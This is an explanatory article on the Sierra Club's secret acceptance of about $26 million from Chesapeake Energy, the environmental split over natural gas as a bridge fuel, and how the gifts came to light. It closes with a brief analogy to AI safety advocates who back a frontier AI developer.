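# The Sierra Club's natural gas money, the environmental split over gas as a bridge fuel, and the lessons for AI safety advocates

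## What was the argument over natural gas about?

Natural gas is a fossil fuel that power companies burn to make electricity, as they do coal. In the late 2000s the American environmental movement split over whether to support it. Leaders of several large national groups backed gas as a "bridge fuel", meaning a less harmful fuel to use in place of coal until clean sources could take over. Many local activists, including some members of those groups, were trying to keep gas drillers out of their counties. The Sierra Club, one of the country's oldest and largest environmental organisations, had people on both sides. Between 2007 and 2010 it secretly took about $26 million from people at the gas company Chesapeake Energy and from the company's subsidiaries to pay for its campaign against coal.

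### Coal power in 2007

Coal made about half of US electricity in 2007, and wind and solar together made less than 1 percent. Utilities had mainly built gas-fired plants through the 1980s and 1990s. Gas prices jumped in 2000 and, according to Environmental Protection's *Coal Power Reportedly Losing Popularity* (2008), utilities went back to coal.

In the spring of 2007, Erik Shuster of the US Department of Energy's National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) posted a routine update of a list of coal projects. NETL's *Tracking New Coal-Fired Power Plants* (2007) listed 151 plants with a combined capacity of 90 gigawatts and a price of $145 billion. A campaigner who came across the list online recalls in Global Energy Monitor's *151 Time Bombs* that the number became the "flash point" for a grassroots movement to stop the plants.

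The number was somewhat inflated. Ten of the 151 plants were already running, nine were on hold, and Shuster warned that developers would probably never build many of the others. By October his count was down to 121. Campaigners could also claim only part of the credit for stopping plants. Environmental Protection reported that of 59 projects that had stalled or been cancelled by January 2008, regulators, courts and local authorities had rejected 15. The sponsors gave up the other 44, for reasons that included rising construction costs, lack of finance and lower forecasts of demand. Still, anyone who took climate change seriously had good reason to treat these plants as an emergency. A coal plant can run for forty years or more, and NETL reproduced a government forecast of 145 gigawatts of new coal capacity by 2030.

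But people who want to stop a power plant have to say where the electricity will come from instead. One answer was energy efficiency and wind, and another was gas, which in 2007 looked expensive and not especially plentiful.

### Fracking, methane and carbon dioxide

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, changed that. It extracts gas or oil from rock that yields little to an ordinary well. Shale, the main example, can hold a lot of gas, but its pores are so small and poorly connected that the gas hardly flows. A crew drills down, often more than a mile, then turns the drill sideways through the shale. It lines the well with steel and cement, punches holes in the lining along the horizontal stretch, and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at a pressure high enough to crack the rock. The sand props the cracks open after the pressure drops. Gas then comes up the well with some of the water, which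 is now salty and dirty and must be reused or disposed of. Engineers had fractured wells for decades, but shale became profitable when they combined the technique with long horizontal wells.

Estimates of supply rose fast. By 2009 the government's Energy Information Administration put the gas that drillers could technically recover at about 1,770 trillion cubic feet, or some 90 years of production at the rate of the time. Less than a seventh of this was proven reserves, and the rest was geologists' estimates. Jan Lundberg, an oil-industry analyst turned environmentalist, argued in *Natural Gas Scam and Folly Again* (2009) that the abundance was a delusion, because North American gas extraction had already peaked and gas fields run out suddenly. He was wrong about supply. Gas became cheaper than coal, as Nexus Media News recounts, and power companies began replacing old coal plants with gas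 generators.

The climate case for gas starts with the fact that burning it emits a little over half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal for the same amount of heat (roughly 53 kilograms per million British thermal units, against about 95 for coal). Natural gas is mostly methane, which has four hydrogen atoms for each carbon atom. When methane burns, the carbon becomes carbon dioxide and the hydrogen becomes water, and both reactions give off heat. Coal has far less hydrogen for each atom of carbon, so more of its heat comes from making carbon dioxide.

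A power plant's efficiency also affects its emissions. A modern combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the exhaust heat of one turbine to drive a second, turns about half of its heat into electricity, while a typical coal plant of the period managed about a third. The gas plant therefore emits roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and the coal plant roughly 1 kilogram. Older and simpler gas plants are less efficient, so "about half", the figure that people on both sides generally used, is a fair estimate of a gas plant's chimney emissions compared with a coal plant's. Gas plants also emit far less of the pollution that causes smog.

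Methane that escapes unburned from wells, pipes and equipment is itself a powerful greenhouse gas. It traps roughly 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over twenty years, according to *The Fraud of "Clean" Natural Gas* (John, Leber and Allen, 2026). Leaks therefore reduce the advantage that gas has over coal when burned, and scientists went on to dispute by how much for years.

### Where the phrase "bridge fuel" came from

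Coal was called a bridge before natural gas was. In 1980 the World Coal Study, a project of 80 people from 16 countries, published *Coal: Bridge to the Future*. Science News' *Coal* (1980) was subtitled "Energy Bridge to the 21st Century". Officials at the time believed gas was running short, and a 1978 federal law restricted its use in new power plants.

Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Energy Transition Bridge Fuel* dates the idea of gas as a bridge to the energy crisis of the 1970s. John and colleagues cite an internal Exxon memo from October 1979, written by a summer employee. In one of its scenarios, governments encourage the use of gas from 1990 onwards to limit coal burning until non-fossil fuels are ready. The phrase "bridge fuel" reached the public later. Congress lifted the restrictions on gas in May 1987, and in July 1988 the *Washington Post* used the phrase in an article about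 how gas and nuclear companies hoped to benefit from concern over the greenhouse effect. The article paraphrased Michael German, a vice president of the American Gas Association, as calling gas "the least harmful alternative" while the world looked for longer-lasting solutions. In 1989, a study paid for by 28 gas companies called gas a "bridging fuel" to 2010, by which time, it said, renewable sources "might be nearly ready".

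So the industry did much to spread the phrase, and it courted environmentalists in particular. In 1985, more than twenty years before Chesapeake's first gift, the association set up a task force that included representatives of the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Lundberg remembers "bridge fuel" as a buzzword in 1988 and says the association was giving generous grants to large environmental groups that repeated it. He had hoped for a grant himself before he rejected the argument.

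John and colleagues go further and call the bridge a fraud, arguing that the companies always planned a long-term future for gas. They write for the Center for Climate Integrity, a group that helps communities and officials hold oil and gas companies to account, and their title is an accusation as well as a finding. Their documents are good evidence about the companies. For example, the Sierra Club's archived files include a 1990 issue of the association's newsletter for environmental groups. Its writers quoted the climate scientist Stephen Schneider in support of gas but left out his warning that switching from coal would help only if the industry kept leaks under tight control. There is weaker evidence in the documents that the industry fooled the environmentalists, since someone who disliked coal and saw how little wind power there was might easily have decided without the industry's help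 that gas could serve as a bridge.

Environmentalists were already arguing about gas as a bridge fuel in 1993, in a magazine article quoted by the energy historian Robert Bradley. Jay Hair, president of the National Wildlife Federation, accepted gas if work on renewables and efficiency sped up, "so that the bridge gets us where we want to go". Fred Munson of Greenpeace replied that gas was "paving over" those programmes and that, with methane leaks, it was no better than coal. Supporters of gas also disagreed about how long the transition would take. Ken Lay, the head of the gas and energy-trading company Enron, expected renewables to supply a big share of energy "within a century or so" and all of it in 200 to 300 years, according to MasterResource, Bradley's free-market blog.

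Shale gas revived the idea of gas as a bridge fuel. Its standard statement is *Natural Gas: A Bridge Fuel for the 21st Century*, an August 2009 memo by John Podesta and Tim Wirth. Podesta had been President Clinton's chief of staff and ran the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. Wirth was a former senator who had worked on climate policy in the Clinton administration. The House of Representatives had just passed a climate bill, and Podesta and Wirth wanted it to include more support for gas.

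### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the bridge argument needs four things to be true:

1. Gas is less harmful than coal.
2. More gas will replace coal, and not something cleaner.
3. Regulators can keep the harms of producing gas within acceptable limits.
4. Gas will give way to clean power in time.

Most of the public argument in 2009 was about the first premise, which is the easiest to defend. The case for gas depends at least as much on the second. Suppose that gas power emits half as much as coal power, leaving leaks aside. Each kilowatt-hour of gas power then cuts emissions by a certain amount if it replaces coal, and raises them by the same amount if it replaces wind. If gas displaces only coal and carbon-free power, new gas cuts emissions only when more than half of it displaces coal. Podesta and Wirth did not assume that this would happen by itself. They asked for payments to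 retire old coal plants, and for a rule that grid operators count the cost of carbon when they choose which plants to run first.

On the third premise, they proposed requiring medium and large producers to capture their methane, which until then was voluntary, and they supported public disclosure of toxic chemicals used in production. They also called for a comprehensive study of how gas production affects air, water, land and the climate. The request was sensible, but by making it they conceded that the facts needed to judge the premise were not yet available. Dow Jones reported in December 2009 that few independent studies had examined how widespread the problems with drilling were.

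The fourth premise is the weakest in the memo's version. The memo includes incentives for renewable power and storage, but its summary gives no date by which gas use should decline. It describes the economy after the transition as running on efficiency, renewables and "low-carbon fossil fuels such as natural gas", which, read literally, means that gas would remain in use.

Cheap shale gas made the second premise more plausible, because there was now enough gas to replace a lot of coal. It made the fourth less plausible, because there was no obvious reason to stop using a cheap and abundant fuel. Resources for the Future's *New U.S. Gas Supplies a Bridge to Low-Carbon Future* (2009) said that new gas could help the country reach its climate goals if effective climate policy came with it, but that without limits on carbon dioxide it could hold back other low-carbon sources. The climate bill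 failed in the Senate the following year. According to Cooper's *Natural Gas Reconsidered* (2011), the old conventional wisdom was that gas would serve as a bridge and then fade away, but the new discoveries offered "a very different vision".

A person could accept all four premises and still see no reason for an environmental group to promote gas, rather than fight coal and leave the advertising to the gas companies. The industry had its own lobbying effort, which Dow Jones put at $80 million. It could not so easily buy environmentalists' credibility, which seems to have been valuable. According to the same report, the groups' support helped the industry win key backers in Congress.

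### The people involved

The Sierra Club works differently from most large environmental groups. Its members elect the board of directors, which appoints an executive director to run the national staff. Volunteers run the chapters, which cover a state or part of one, and the local groups below them. The national office and the chapters can therefore disagree in public, and they did over gas. Carl Pope, executive director until early 2010, toured the country promoting gas, sometimes alongside Chesapeake's chief executive. TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* quotes his ranking from early 2008: use renewables as much as possible, then gas, then oil, with coal last. In the same period, the New York chapter called for a statewide ban on most gas drilling.

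The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) also backed gas as a bridge fuel. Both are professional organisations of lawyers, scientists and policy staff. They don't have chapters like the Sierra Club's, but they also heard from angry people in drilling areas. By the end of 2009 NRDC was pressing for stricter regulation and EDF was working with companies on better safeguards.

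The local anti-drilling groups were mostly new. Dow Jones described one meeting that December, where more than 50 people filled the library of a town of 2,500 near Syracuse, New York, to hear about the thousands of acres nearby that landowners had leased for drilling. The groups mostly disputed the third premise. They feared for their water and air, and evidence about smokestack emissions could not settle whether drilling would harm either, so they could object to drilling without disputing that gas was better than coal for the climate.

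The central figure on the industry's side was Aubrey McClendon, who had co-founded Chesapeake in 1989 and made it one of the country's largest gas producers, largely by adopting fracking and horizontal drilling early. He had a commercial interest in the second premise, because any utility that cancelled or closed a coal plant might buy gas instead. He may well have believed the environmental case too. "I feel we're on the right side of history here," he told the reporter.

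Some AI safety advocates support one frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, because they consider it less dangerous than its rivals. The case is relevant to AI safety advocates because this reasoning is much like the argument for gas as a bridge fuel.

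## How did the Sierra Club come to take Chesapeake's money, and how did it come out?

Aubrey McClendon was paying to fight coal before he approached the Sierra Club. On 5 February 2007 the main daily newspapers in Texas carried advertisements against the coal plants that utilities wanted to build there. The sponsor called itself the Texas Clean Sky Coalition and quoted facts from the website of Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund). Environmental Defense (2007) issued a clarification the same day. Nobody had told it about the advertisements, and it worried that readers would think it opposed every kind of coal plant. Its regional director, Jim Marston, said of the coalition, "We don't know who they are or where they're from."

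Chesapeake was one of the campaign's backers, as Hohmann (2007) reported that March for a West Virginia newspaper in *Chesapeake Energy Declares "Coal Is Filthy"*. The campaign had a budget of more than $1 million and showed faces smudged with black make-up, with the slogan "Coal Is Filthy". Chesapeake also drilled for gas in West Virginia, where coal generated more than 98 percent of the electricity and provided many jobs. The governor, a friend of McClendon's, said he was disappointed. A company spokesman apologised to any West Virginians who had taken offence and said the message was only for Texas.

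The complaints soon reached Washington. A West Virginia congressman who chaired the House Natural Resources Committee accused the gas side of trying to "bamboozle" the public, and the coal industry's trade association protested to the oil and gas producers' association. *Chesapeake Dropping "Coal Is Filthy" Campaign* (Hohmann, 2007) reports that the company withdrew its support for the advertisements in late April. A vice president said that criticising coal was "no longer a useful message". McClendon would instead set up a group in Washington, the American Clean Skies Foundation, to educate people about natural gas.

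### McClendon's call to Carl Pope

Carl Pope gives his side of what happened next in *Going After Goliath*, his opening chapter in a 2017 book he wrote with former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. In February 2007, about a hundred Sierra Club leaders met in Tucson, Arizona, to choose their next campaigns. Anyone with an idea stood at a whiteboard, and the others walked over to whichever pitch they liked. Almost half of them ended up with Bruce Nilles, a Club lawyer from the Midwest who wanted to fight every one of the 150 or so proposed coal plants. When Pope asked him who would help, Nilles said he had no idea if anyone would.

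Small family foundations and some leaders of the young solar industry paid for the first lawyers. The lawyers discovered that two plants in the Midwest were well under construction without the necessary permits, and used this to force a settlement that let the companies finish the plants if they shut their oldest ones and bought an equal amount of wind power. But the large foundations thought stopping all the plants was implausible, and preferred to pay for fights over a few in the hope of better pollution controls. The Club's plan seemed to be working, but nobody was willing to fund it on the scale it needed.

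McClendon called later that spring. Pope recalls that McClendon was frustrated because the boom in coal plants was keeping gas out of the market. McClendon had already intervened against two coal plants, in Texas and Oklahoma, and had noticed that the Sierra Club was fighting others. He offered $5 million for the first year. Pope writes that McClendon gave anonymously because he "wasn't eager to have his coal competitors on his back".

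That explanation is believable, since McClendon had just seen how the coal industry and its politicians reacted to the Texas advertisements. But it covers only the donor's motive, and Pope does not say whether the Club had its own reasons for wanting secrecy, or which of its leaders knew. It would have been hard to tell the Club's members, who then numbered about 700,000, without the coal companies finding out. More surprisingly, the secret was also kept from people inside the organisation. In a 2012 e-mail thread titled *It is impossible to overstate the damage*, a volunteer on the Beyond Coal campaign team wrote that neither he nor the team's other volunteer had known about the money, although all of it went to their campaign.

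McClendon was also an odd political ally for the Club. Pope's chapter begins on election night in November 2004, with his despair at John Kerry's defeat, which thousands of Sierra Club volunteers had worked to prevent. McClendon had helped fund the Swift Boat attacks on Kerry's war record in that election, according to a profile by Jeff Goodell that Common Dreams (2012) quoted. Pope's chapter doesn't mention this. Perhaps $5 million a year made him willing to overlook it. At a United Nations climate conference six months after the call, a boilermakers' union official told Pope that the Club couldn't possibly take on 150 plants. Pope replied that it now had the money and staff to challenge every one.

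How much credit the gas money deserves for this depends partly on when Beyond Coal began, and the sources give different dates. Pope dates it to the Tucson meeting in 2007 and counts three early victories before McClendon called. Michael Brune, his successor as executive director, wrote in the Sierra Club's February 2012 public statement, *Clean Energy*, that the campaign started in 2002 and had stopped several dozen plants by the autumn of 2005. In *Inside the War on Coal*, Grunwald (2015) says it started in 2010. These dates are fairly easy to reconcile, because a three-person effort began in 2002, the Club adopted it as a national campaign in 2007, and it turned to closing existing plants around 2010.

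The accounts of the early victories are harder to reconcile, since Pope counts three and Brune several dozen. Pope was running the Club at the time and Brune was not, but Pope was writing ten years later and telling an underdog story. If Pope is right, Chesapeake's money turned a small legal team into a national campaign, whereas if Brune is right, it enlarged a campaign that was already winning.

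### "New friends"

In 2008 McClendon told Chesapeake's shareholders that "finally, we made some new friends this year". *Alliance between Natural Gas Industry, Environmental Groups Fractures* (Eilperin and Mufson, 2012) quotes him describing a collaboration, which he thought unique in the industry, with "leading environmental organizations" on matters where their interests might align. So McClendon told shareholders about the alliance, even if he didn't tell them which groups he was paying.

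Readers of the trade press could also have suspected an arrangement. Around the start of 2008, Pope gave an interview to Oil and Gas Investor on the day of an energy conference in Houston, where McClendon also spoke. The magazine said the Club's new relationship with gas producers had surprised the industry, and that insiders were calling it a "first date" and not yet "a wedding". Chesapeake had by then been funding Beyond Coal for about half a year.

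When Pope and McClendon travelled together to promote gas in 2009, their audiences had no way of knowing that McClendon was paying for Pope's biggest campaign. *Sierra Club's Pro-Gas Dilemma* (Casselman, 2009), published in the *Wall Street Journal* that December, reported the joint appearances but not the money, because only a small circle knew about it. The article still upset Beth Little, an activist in the West Virginia chapter whom Casselman had quoted. She told fellow activists by e-mail that she had learned of Pope's involvement with the industry from the article and found it "pretty disturbing". She wrote that travelling with a gas company and promoting it was different from working with it to reduce its damage. She sometimes thought of cancelling her membership.

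### Brune ends the gifts

Brune took over in March 2010. He came from the Rainforest Action Network, a smaller, more confrontational group that used direct protest and civil disobedience. He says he learned about the gifts soon after he arrived, but he doesn't give a date.

On 1 June Brune (2010) sent the Club's staff, board and volunteer leaders a long memo on gas, *Natural Gas Initiative*. He promised members in drilling areas that "The Sierra Club has your back" and announced a campaign for stricter regulation. He also defended the existing policy, which accepted gas as part of the transition away from coal, and said the Club had reached it by "its standard democratic processes". He did not mention that a gas company was one of the Club's largest donors. He may not have known yet. If he did, he left out the fact his readers would most have wanted when judging the policy.

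Brune certainly knew by August, when he sent the board a memo recommending that the Club break its financial ties with Chesapeake at once. He wrote, in a passage TIME later quoted, that the "size and secrecy" of the gifts had "prevented us from having an open and candid relationship with our supporters". The board agreed and barred gifts from all fossil fuel companies and their executives. In September its chairman, Robin Mann, explained the decision in another memo. She wrote that the Club still saw gas as a "flawed but necessary transition fuel" and therefore had to push harder for regulation, which it could not do if anyone doubted its independence.

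Mann's memo doesn't fit very well with Brune's 2012 account. Brune wrote that the Club's view of gas had already changed by the time he took over, and that he made sure its policy changed too. But in September 2010 the board was still calling gas necessary, as Brune himself had in June. When the board gave up the money, it had decided to seek regulation of the gas industry, but not yet to oppose it.

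By Brune's account, the refusal cost the Club another $30 million that Chesapeake had verbally promised. He said the money "would have been a quarter of our budget for an entire year", which implies a yearly budget of about $120 million. Barringer (2012), in *Answering For Taking a Driller's Cash*, found in the Sierra Club Foundation's tax return that income from dues and donations had already fallen from $56 million to $39 million in the recession, the year before the gifts ended. The promised $30 million was more than three quarters of that lower figure, and the Club had to cut staff.

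Chesapeake's spokesman, Jim Gipson, told TIME that the two sides had "mutually agreed in 2010 to end our funding", but Brune insists that the Club decided alone. The two memos support him, because they show the executive director making a case and the board accepting it for reasons unrelated to the donor's wishes. They don't rule out that Chesapeake was also losing interest by then. The $30 million was a spoken promise, and Brune's word is the only evidence of how firm it was.

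TIME wrote of "over $25 million" and Brune of "more than $26 million", both consistent with the $26.1 million that Eilperin and Mufson give. Most of the money came from McClendon, and the rest came from other people and subsidiaries connected with Chesapeake. Eilperin and Mufson place the Club's refusal of further money in 2011, but the memos contradict that date. Coal Age reports that the Club turned down a further $50 million, but no other account gives that figure for the refused gift. Bloomberg gave $50 million, so the magazine may have confused the two.

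### Silence, and a gift in public

The board had ended the gifts partly because they were secret, but it then kept them secret for nearly eighteen more months. In an e-mailed statement to Barringer, Brune wrote that after learning of the gifts, "I realized this would be controversial information", and that he and the board chose to work on "immediate priorities" such as the new gas campaign and the new gift rules. As the *Washington Examiner* pointed out, the law does not require a tax-exempt group of the Club's type to make its donors public, and many of the Club's donors were anonymous. Still, Brune's explanation implies that the Club didn't tell its members about the gifts because it expected them to object.

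Lisa Wright, who sat on the executive committee of the Finger Lakes chapter in upstate New York, came close to the truth about the gas money in spring 2011. She wanted the Club to oppose fracking outright, and on 3 May she resigned her membership in an angry e-mail to Brune, which the reporter Russell Mokhiber later published in CounterPunch. She called the national office arrogant and out of touch, and wrote that public relations could not cure "the underlying problem of your corporate associations".

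Brune thanked her and wrote that "we do not receive any money from Aubrey McClendon, nor his company Chesapeake", or from the rest of the gas industry. "Hopefully this will alleviate some concerns," he added. Both claims about funding were true on 11 May 2011, but would have been false nine months earlier, before the board's decision. Wright took him to mean, as almost anyone would have, that the Club had never received such money.

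Two months later, in July 2011, Bloomberg, who was then mayor of New York, pledged $50 million over four years to Beyond Coal at a press conference with Brune outside a coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia. This was about twice what Chesapeake had given over a similar period. According to his foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, the gift would cover a third of the campaign's planned budget, and the Club would use it to double the campaign's staff to 200 and expand from 15 states to 45. Pope, who had stayed on as the Club's chairman, writes that the gift grew out of a lunch at which he told a Bloomberg aide, Kevin Sheekey, about the plan to close existing coal plants.

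So within a year, a donor who was happy to appear on camera had replaced the money the Club refused. Brune could not have counted on this in August 2010. But it suggests that by 2011 the campaign no longer needed a donor who insisted on secrecy, perhaps because it could now point to four years of results that Chesapeake had helped pay for.

In the Sierra Club's *The Coal Stops Here*, his magazine column about the Bloomberg gift, Brune described a "once-tiny campaign" that had beaten a well-funded coal lobby with "all the passion and commitment we could muster", but he did not mention the $26 million. That November, when Pope stepped down as chairman, Brune wrote a warm farewell, the Sierra Club's *Thanks, Carl* (2011), which did not mention the money either.

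### The week the story broke

In late January 2012 Mokhiber, who edits the Washington newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter, published an article about Chesapeake's drilling in West Virginia. An insider then called him with a tip that the Sierra Club had taken the company's money. He described what followed in the newsletter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don't Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012).

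On Monday 30 January, Mokhiber asked the Club whether it was taking money from Chesapeake. While he waited, he called two activists in the West Virginia chapter, Beth Little and its chairman, Jim Sconyers, who e-mailed Brune to ask whether the Club had taken any. Brune replied on Tuesday that "We do not and will not take any money from Chesapeake", and said the same of every other gas company. The Club's spokeswoman sent Mokhiber nearly the same sentence at the same time. He wrote back that he understood about the present and the future, and asked whether the Club had taken money in the past. He heard nothing on Wednesday. On Thursday evening, 2 February, the spokeswoman offered him an interview with Brune at 7.30 and suggested that he look at a story TIME had just posted.

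Brune's defence, as Mokhiber reports it, was that "do not and will not" could not mislead anyone because it did not address the past. This is a poor defence of the May e-mail, which answered Wright's complaint about corporate associations in general. (Sandra Steingraber, a writer who took up her case, says that Wright had asked directly about money, but the passages Mokhiber published contain no such question.) It is a worse defence of the January e-mail. By Mokhiber's account, Little and Sconyers, one of whom chaired a Club chapter, had asked whether the Club *had taken* money, and Brune replied only about the present and future.

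Mokhiber concluded that the Club went to TIME to keep the story from breaking in his newsletter, and the timing certainly suggests he was right. TIME's exclusive quoted internal memos and an interview in which Brune admitted that he hadn't slept well the night before. Pope did not answer the magazine's e-mails. Eilperin and Mufson say that Brune disclosed the gifts to TIME. Brune said he did so because President Obama had praised gas drilling in his recent State of the Union speech, and the Club needed to speak against it more forcefully. He may have meant it, but the speech doesn't explain what he told Little and Sconyers two days before the story ran, whereas a reporter already having the tip does.

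### Reactions, and Steingraber's letter

On the evening of the TIME story, Brune posted the statement saying that the Club could not "accept money from an industry we need to change". He opened by asking whether the reader had ever had to turn away millions of dollars. A few sentences later he mentioned that the Club had accepted $26 million, but he did not discuss the secrecy.

Members' responses were mixed. In a Politico report by Bob King from the next day, reposted by the Florida blog Eye on Miami (2012), December McSherry, a former member in Florida, said the gifts proved that the Club was "no longer a grassroots organization". She had been through a similar dispute in 2008, when members objected to a deal in which the bleach maker Clorox paid the Club to endorse its "green" cleaning products. Sconyers was more forgiving, even though Brune had sent him the misleading e-mail that same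 week. He called the donations "unfortunate" and said that everyone had probably thought them a good idea at the time. A Pennsylvania anti-drilling activist said it wasn't necessarily good to criticise people for how long they had taken to recognise the problem, but he wanted other groups to disclose any gas money they had taken.

Some New York activists had long suspected that something was wrong, because they couldn't otherwise explain why the national office was holding back on fracking. One of them wrote in the Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012) that many who had shared the suspicion were "actually relieved" when Brune disclosed the money. Another New York leader wrote in a separate Sierra Club article (2012) that the former chief had "violated our trust" but that the news was no reason to panic, because the Club's real work went on in its chapters.

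The American Lung Association also took donations from Chesapeake, according to Drajem (2012), in *Sierra Club Spurns $30 Million Gift as Fracking Turns Toxic*. Ken Cook, the president of the Environmental Working Group, told Barringer that his organisation had once accepted money from trial lawyers for research on asbestos lawsuits, in which such lawyers have an obvious interest. "We disclosed," he said. The group drew criticism for it, and the press paid less attention to the research. Cook admired Pope and thought the Club's leaders had concentrated so hard on coal that their judgement got "muddied". He found the secrecy particularly troubling.

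Steingraber's reply was the harshest and probably the most widely read. She was a scientist and author who lived above the Marcellus Shale in upstate New York, where gas companies had leased 40 percent of the land in her county. The Sierra Club's magazine had once called her "the new Rachel Carson", after the author of *Silent Spring*, and her publishers had printed the phrase on her book jackets since 1999. She had recently won a $100,000 environmental prize and given it to the fight against fracking. *Breaking Up with the Sierra Club*, her open letter to the Club, began "I'm through with you." It first appeared on the blog of *Orion* magazine, and Common Dreams carried it in late March 2012.

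She objected to both the gifts and the apology. She asked whether someone who truly wanted to atone would seek credit for not taking more. She had waited more than a month to see whether the Club, now free of "the silence that money bought", would support a ban on fracking in New York or at least a national moratorium, and whether Brune would ask Lisa Wright's forgiveness. None of this had happened. She told the Club to take back its endorsement, sell its assets and compensate people whose water had gone bad.

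She also accused the Club of serving as "political cover for the gas industry" and of having "a hand in setting in motion" the damage from drilling. Those charges go well beyond what anyone had disclosed. Brune maintained that the gifts came with no strings attached, and Chesapeake's payments do not by themselves show what it got in return. Her criticism of the apology is better supported, because the Club had published its explanation only when a reporter was about to break the story, and had led with the part that made it look good.

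### McClendon answers his shareholders

McClendon also had to defend the gifts to people who objected for the opposite reason. In May 2012 the Club launched Beyond Natural Gas, a campaign named and modeled after the one he had funded. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank that owned Chesapeake shares, published *CEO of Chesapeake Energy to Be Questioned About $26 Million Gift* (2012) on 8 June, the day of the company's annual meeting. Its president, David Ridenour, wanted to know why a fossil fuel company was paying people to fight fossil fuels, and what stopped the Club from using the money against gas.

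Jay F. Marks reported in *The Oklahoman* that McClendon had no regrets. "We're in a market share struggle with coal," McClendon said. He credited the campaign with stopping 150 new coal plants and added, "That demand will go to natural gas." The text of Marks's report survives in an e-mail that Kotcon (2012) sent to a list of West Virginia environmentalists.

This is blunter than anything the company had told the public. In February its spokesman was still citing a shared interest in "a clean energy future". McClendon was speaking to investors and had good reason to present the gifts as good business, so the remark doesn't prove that he cared nothing for clean air. But it agrees with what Pope remembers of the call in 2007, when McClendon complained that coal plants were shutting gas out of the market. He seems to have been open with the Club about his motive from the start. The Club, by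 contrast, had said in its announcement of the Bloomberg gift a year earlier that stopping the same plants was "preserving market space for clean energy".

Ridenour complained that McClendon had largely ignored his question about whether the gifts had given the coal industry a reason to fund Beyond Natural Gas in return, and called on the Club to say who was paying for that campaign. McClendon said only that Chesapeake's relationship with the Club was "a little different today than it was a few years ago".

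## Did the money change what the Sierra Club said and did?

Sandra Steingraber believed that Chesapeake's money had bought the Sierra Club's silence, and Michael Brune maintained that the gifts came with no strings attached. Both could be partly right, because a donor can affect an organisation without striking any bargain with it. Four possible effects need separating:

1. Purchase: the group takes up a view it would otherwise have rejected, to get the money or keep it.
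2. Funder selection: the donor finds people who already hold a convenient view and pays for them to grow. Nobody changes their mind.
3. Silence: the group keeps its views but says less than it otherwise would about the harm its donor does.
4. Loss of trust: people who learn of the money stop believing the group, whether or not the money changed anything.

Whether the first three happened depends on what the Club would have done without the gifts. Its written policies from before, during and after the gifts give some idea of that, and so does what similar groups did.

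### Gas policy before and during the gifts

The Club already tolerated gas before Aubrey McClendon called. *The Sierra Club Has a New Interim Energy Policy* (Robertson, 2013), which dates from mid-2006 despite the later date on its web page, describes a draft policy under which the Club would not oppose continued production from existing gas wells. The draft also treated imported liquefied natural gas as a possible transitional fuel. The board adopted the final policy in September 2006, at least six months before the call. This timing is better evidence for Brune than his own 2012 Sierra Club statement, which put the board's acceptance of gas and the first gifts in the same period, as the coal campaign "was gearing up".

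But the 2006 policy accepted much less than Carl Pope later promoted. Darbonne's *Sierra Club Further Explains Its U.S. Natural Gas Position* reprints a Club press memo from early 2008 that quotes the policy's terms. The Club tolerated existing fields but opposed new conventional gas fields and all extraction of gas from coal seams.

The press secretary, David Willett, wrote that memo because of Pope's interview with the trade press in Houston. Hart Energy's *Dear Sierra Club, Do You Take This U.S. Natural Gas Industry?* reported that Pope had said companies could produce more gas at home with new technologies, "and we're in favor of that". The magazine announced that the Club had come out for the gas industry. Willett objected that it had not and that its policy was unchanged. If Chesapeake had simply bought the Club, the press office probably would not have corrected a headline that suited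 the donor so well, although Willett may not have known about the money.

Pope's wording in that interview suggests a subtler kind of influence, in which a donor can change someone's mind honestly by becoming one of the people they ask. When Pope described the opportunity for more production, he cited what "people in the natural gas industry tell me".

The Club's written policy began to change in autumn 2009, when the national office circulated a draft that called gas from shale and tight sandstone "an acceptable transitional fuel" if companies followed best practices. On 4 October, six days before comments were due, Ross Gould of the Atlantic Chapter, which covers New York State, e-mailed other chapters to ask them to object. Gould pointed out that the 2006 policy listed new onshore gas among the resources the Club opposed. Kotcon (2009) forwarded the e-mail to activists in West Virginia.

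While Chesapeake was paying, the Club went from opposing new onshore gas to accepting the kind of gas that Chesapeake drilled for. This is the best evidence that the money bought the change. But the facts about gas also changed in those three years. The 2006 policy rested on the belief that American gas production "may soon reach its peak and then decline", and a fuel that is running out can't replace much coal. By 2009 shale had made that belief obsolete. Even without Chesapeake's money, the board would have had reason to reopen the question, though it might not have reached the same answer.

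### The Atlantic Chapter's call for a ban

The Atlantic Chapter had been working on gas drilling since 2008, when it helped persuade the governor to order a new environmental review that held up permits for new wells. On 17 October 2009 its executive committee called on the state legislature to ban permits for wells that combined horizontal drilling with fracking. The text, which the Sierra Club has put online, is mostly about poisoned water, soil and air and the harm to farming, tourism and local roads. But the committee also disputed the climate case for gas, writing that nobody had yet proved that fracked gas warmed the planet less than coal when methane and emissions from production were included.

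Chris Burger, who co-chaired the chapter's gas drilling task force, wrote in a 2012 Sierra Club article that the national office told the chapter its resolution was "not consistent with existing Club policy". He said some chapter members met Robin Mann, then the Club's vice president for conservation, and several national staff, and were told not to speak publicly about the ban.

The claim about existing policy is odd, because the board had not yet adopted a policy on shale gas and, if Gould read the 2006 text correctly, a ban on new wells was closer to it than Pope's speeches were. The national office could have replied that the passage on new fields mentioned conventional gas and coal seams, but not shale. Still, if the policy was open to two readings, the national office chose the one that favoured gas and asked the chapter not to voice its own. Burger was a party to the dispute and wrote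 after he had learned of the gifts, so he may remember the meeting as more sinister than it was. But Gould's e-mail was written at the time, and it supports Burger's account of the policy.

In November a delegation from the chapter went to San Francisco to meet board members. Burger found that most of them knew very little about fracking. The few officers who knew something about it insisted that best practices and tough regulation would deal with the problems, and that the country needed gas as a bridge. The board had spent three years concentrating on coal, so it might have known this little about fracking even if no donor had given the club money.

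On 21 December 2009 the board adopted its shale gas policy, which Adams (2012) quotes in part in *Not so strange bedfellows*. The Club would oppose any drilling project that did not follow best management practices, even where the law allowed lower standards, and chapters could oppose specific projects that were badly sited or badly run. As written, the policy was fairly demanding. In June 2010, Brune said the Club opposed projects whose operators did not disclose the contents of their fracking fluids, which many companies treated as a trade secret at the time.

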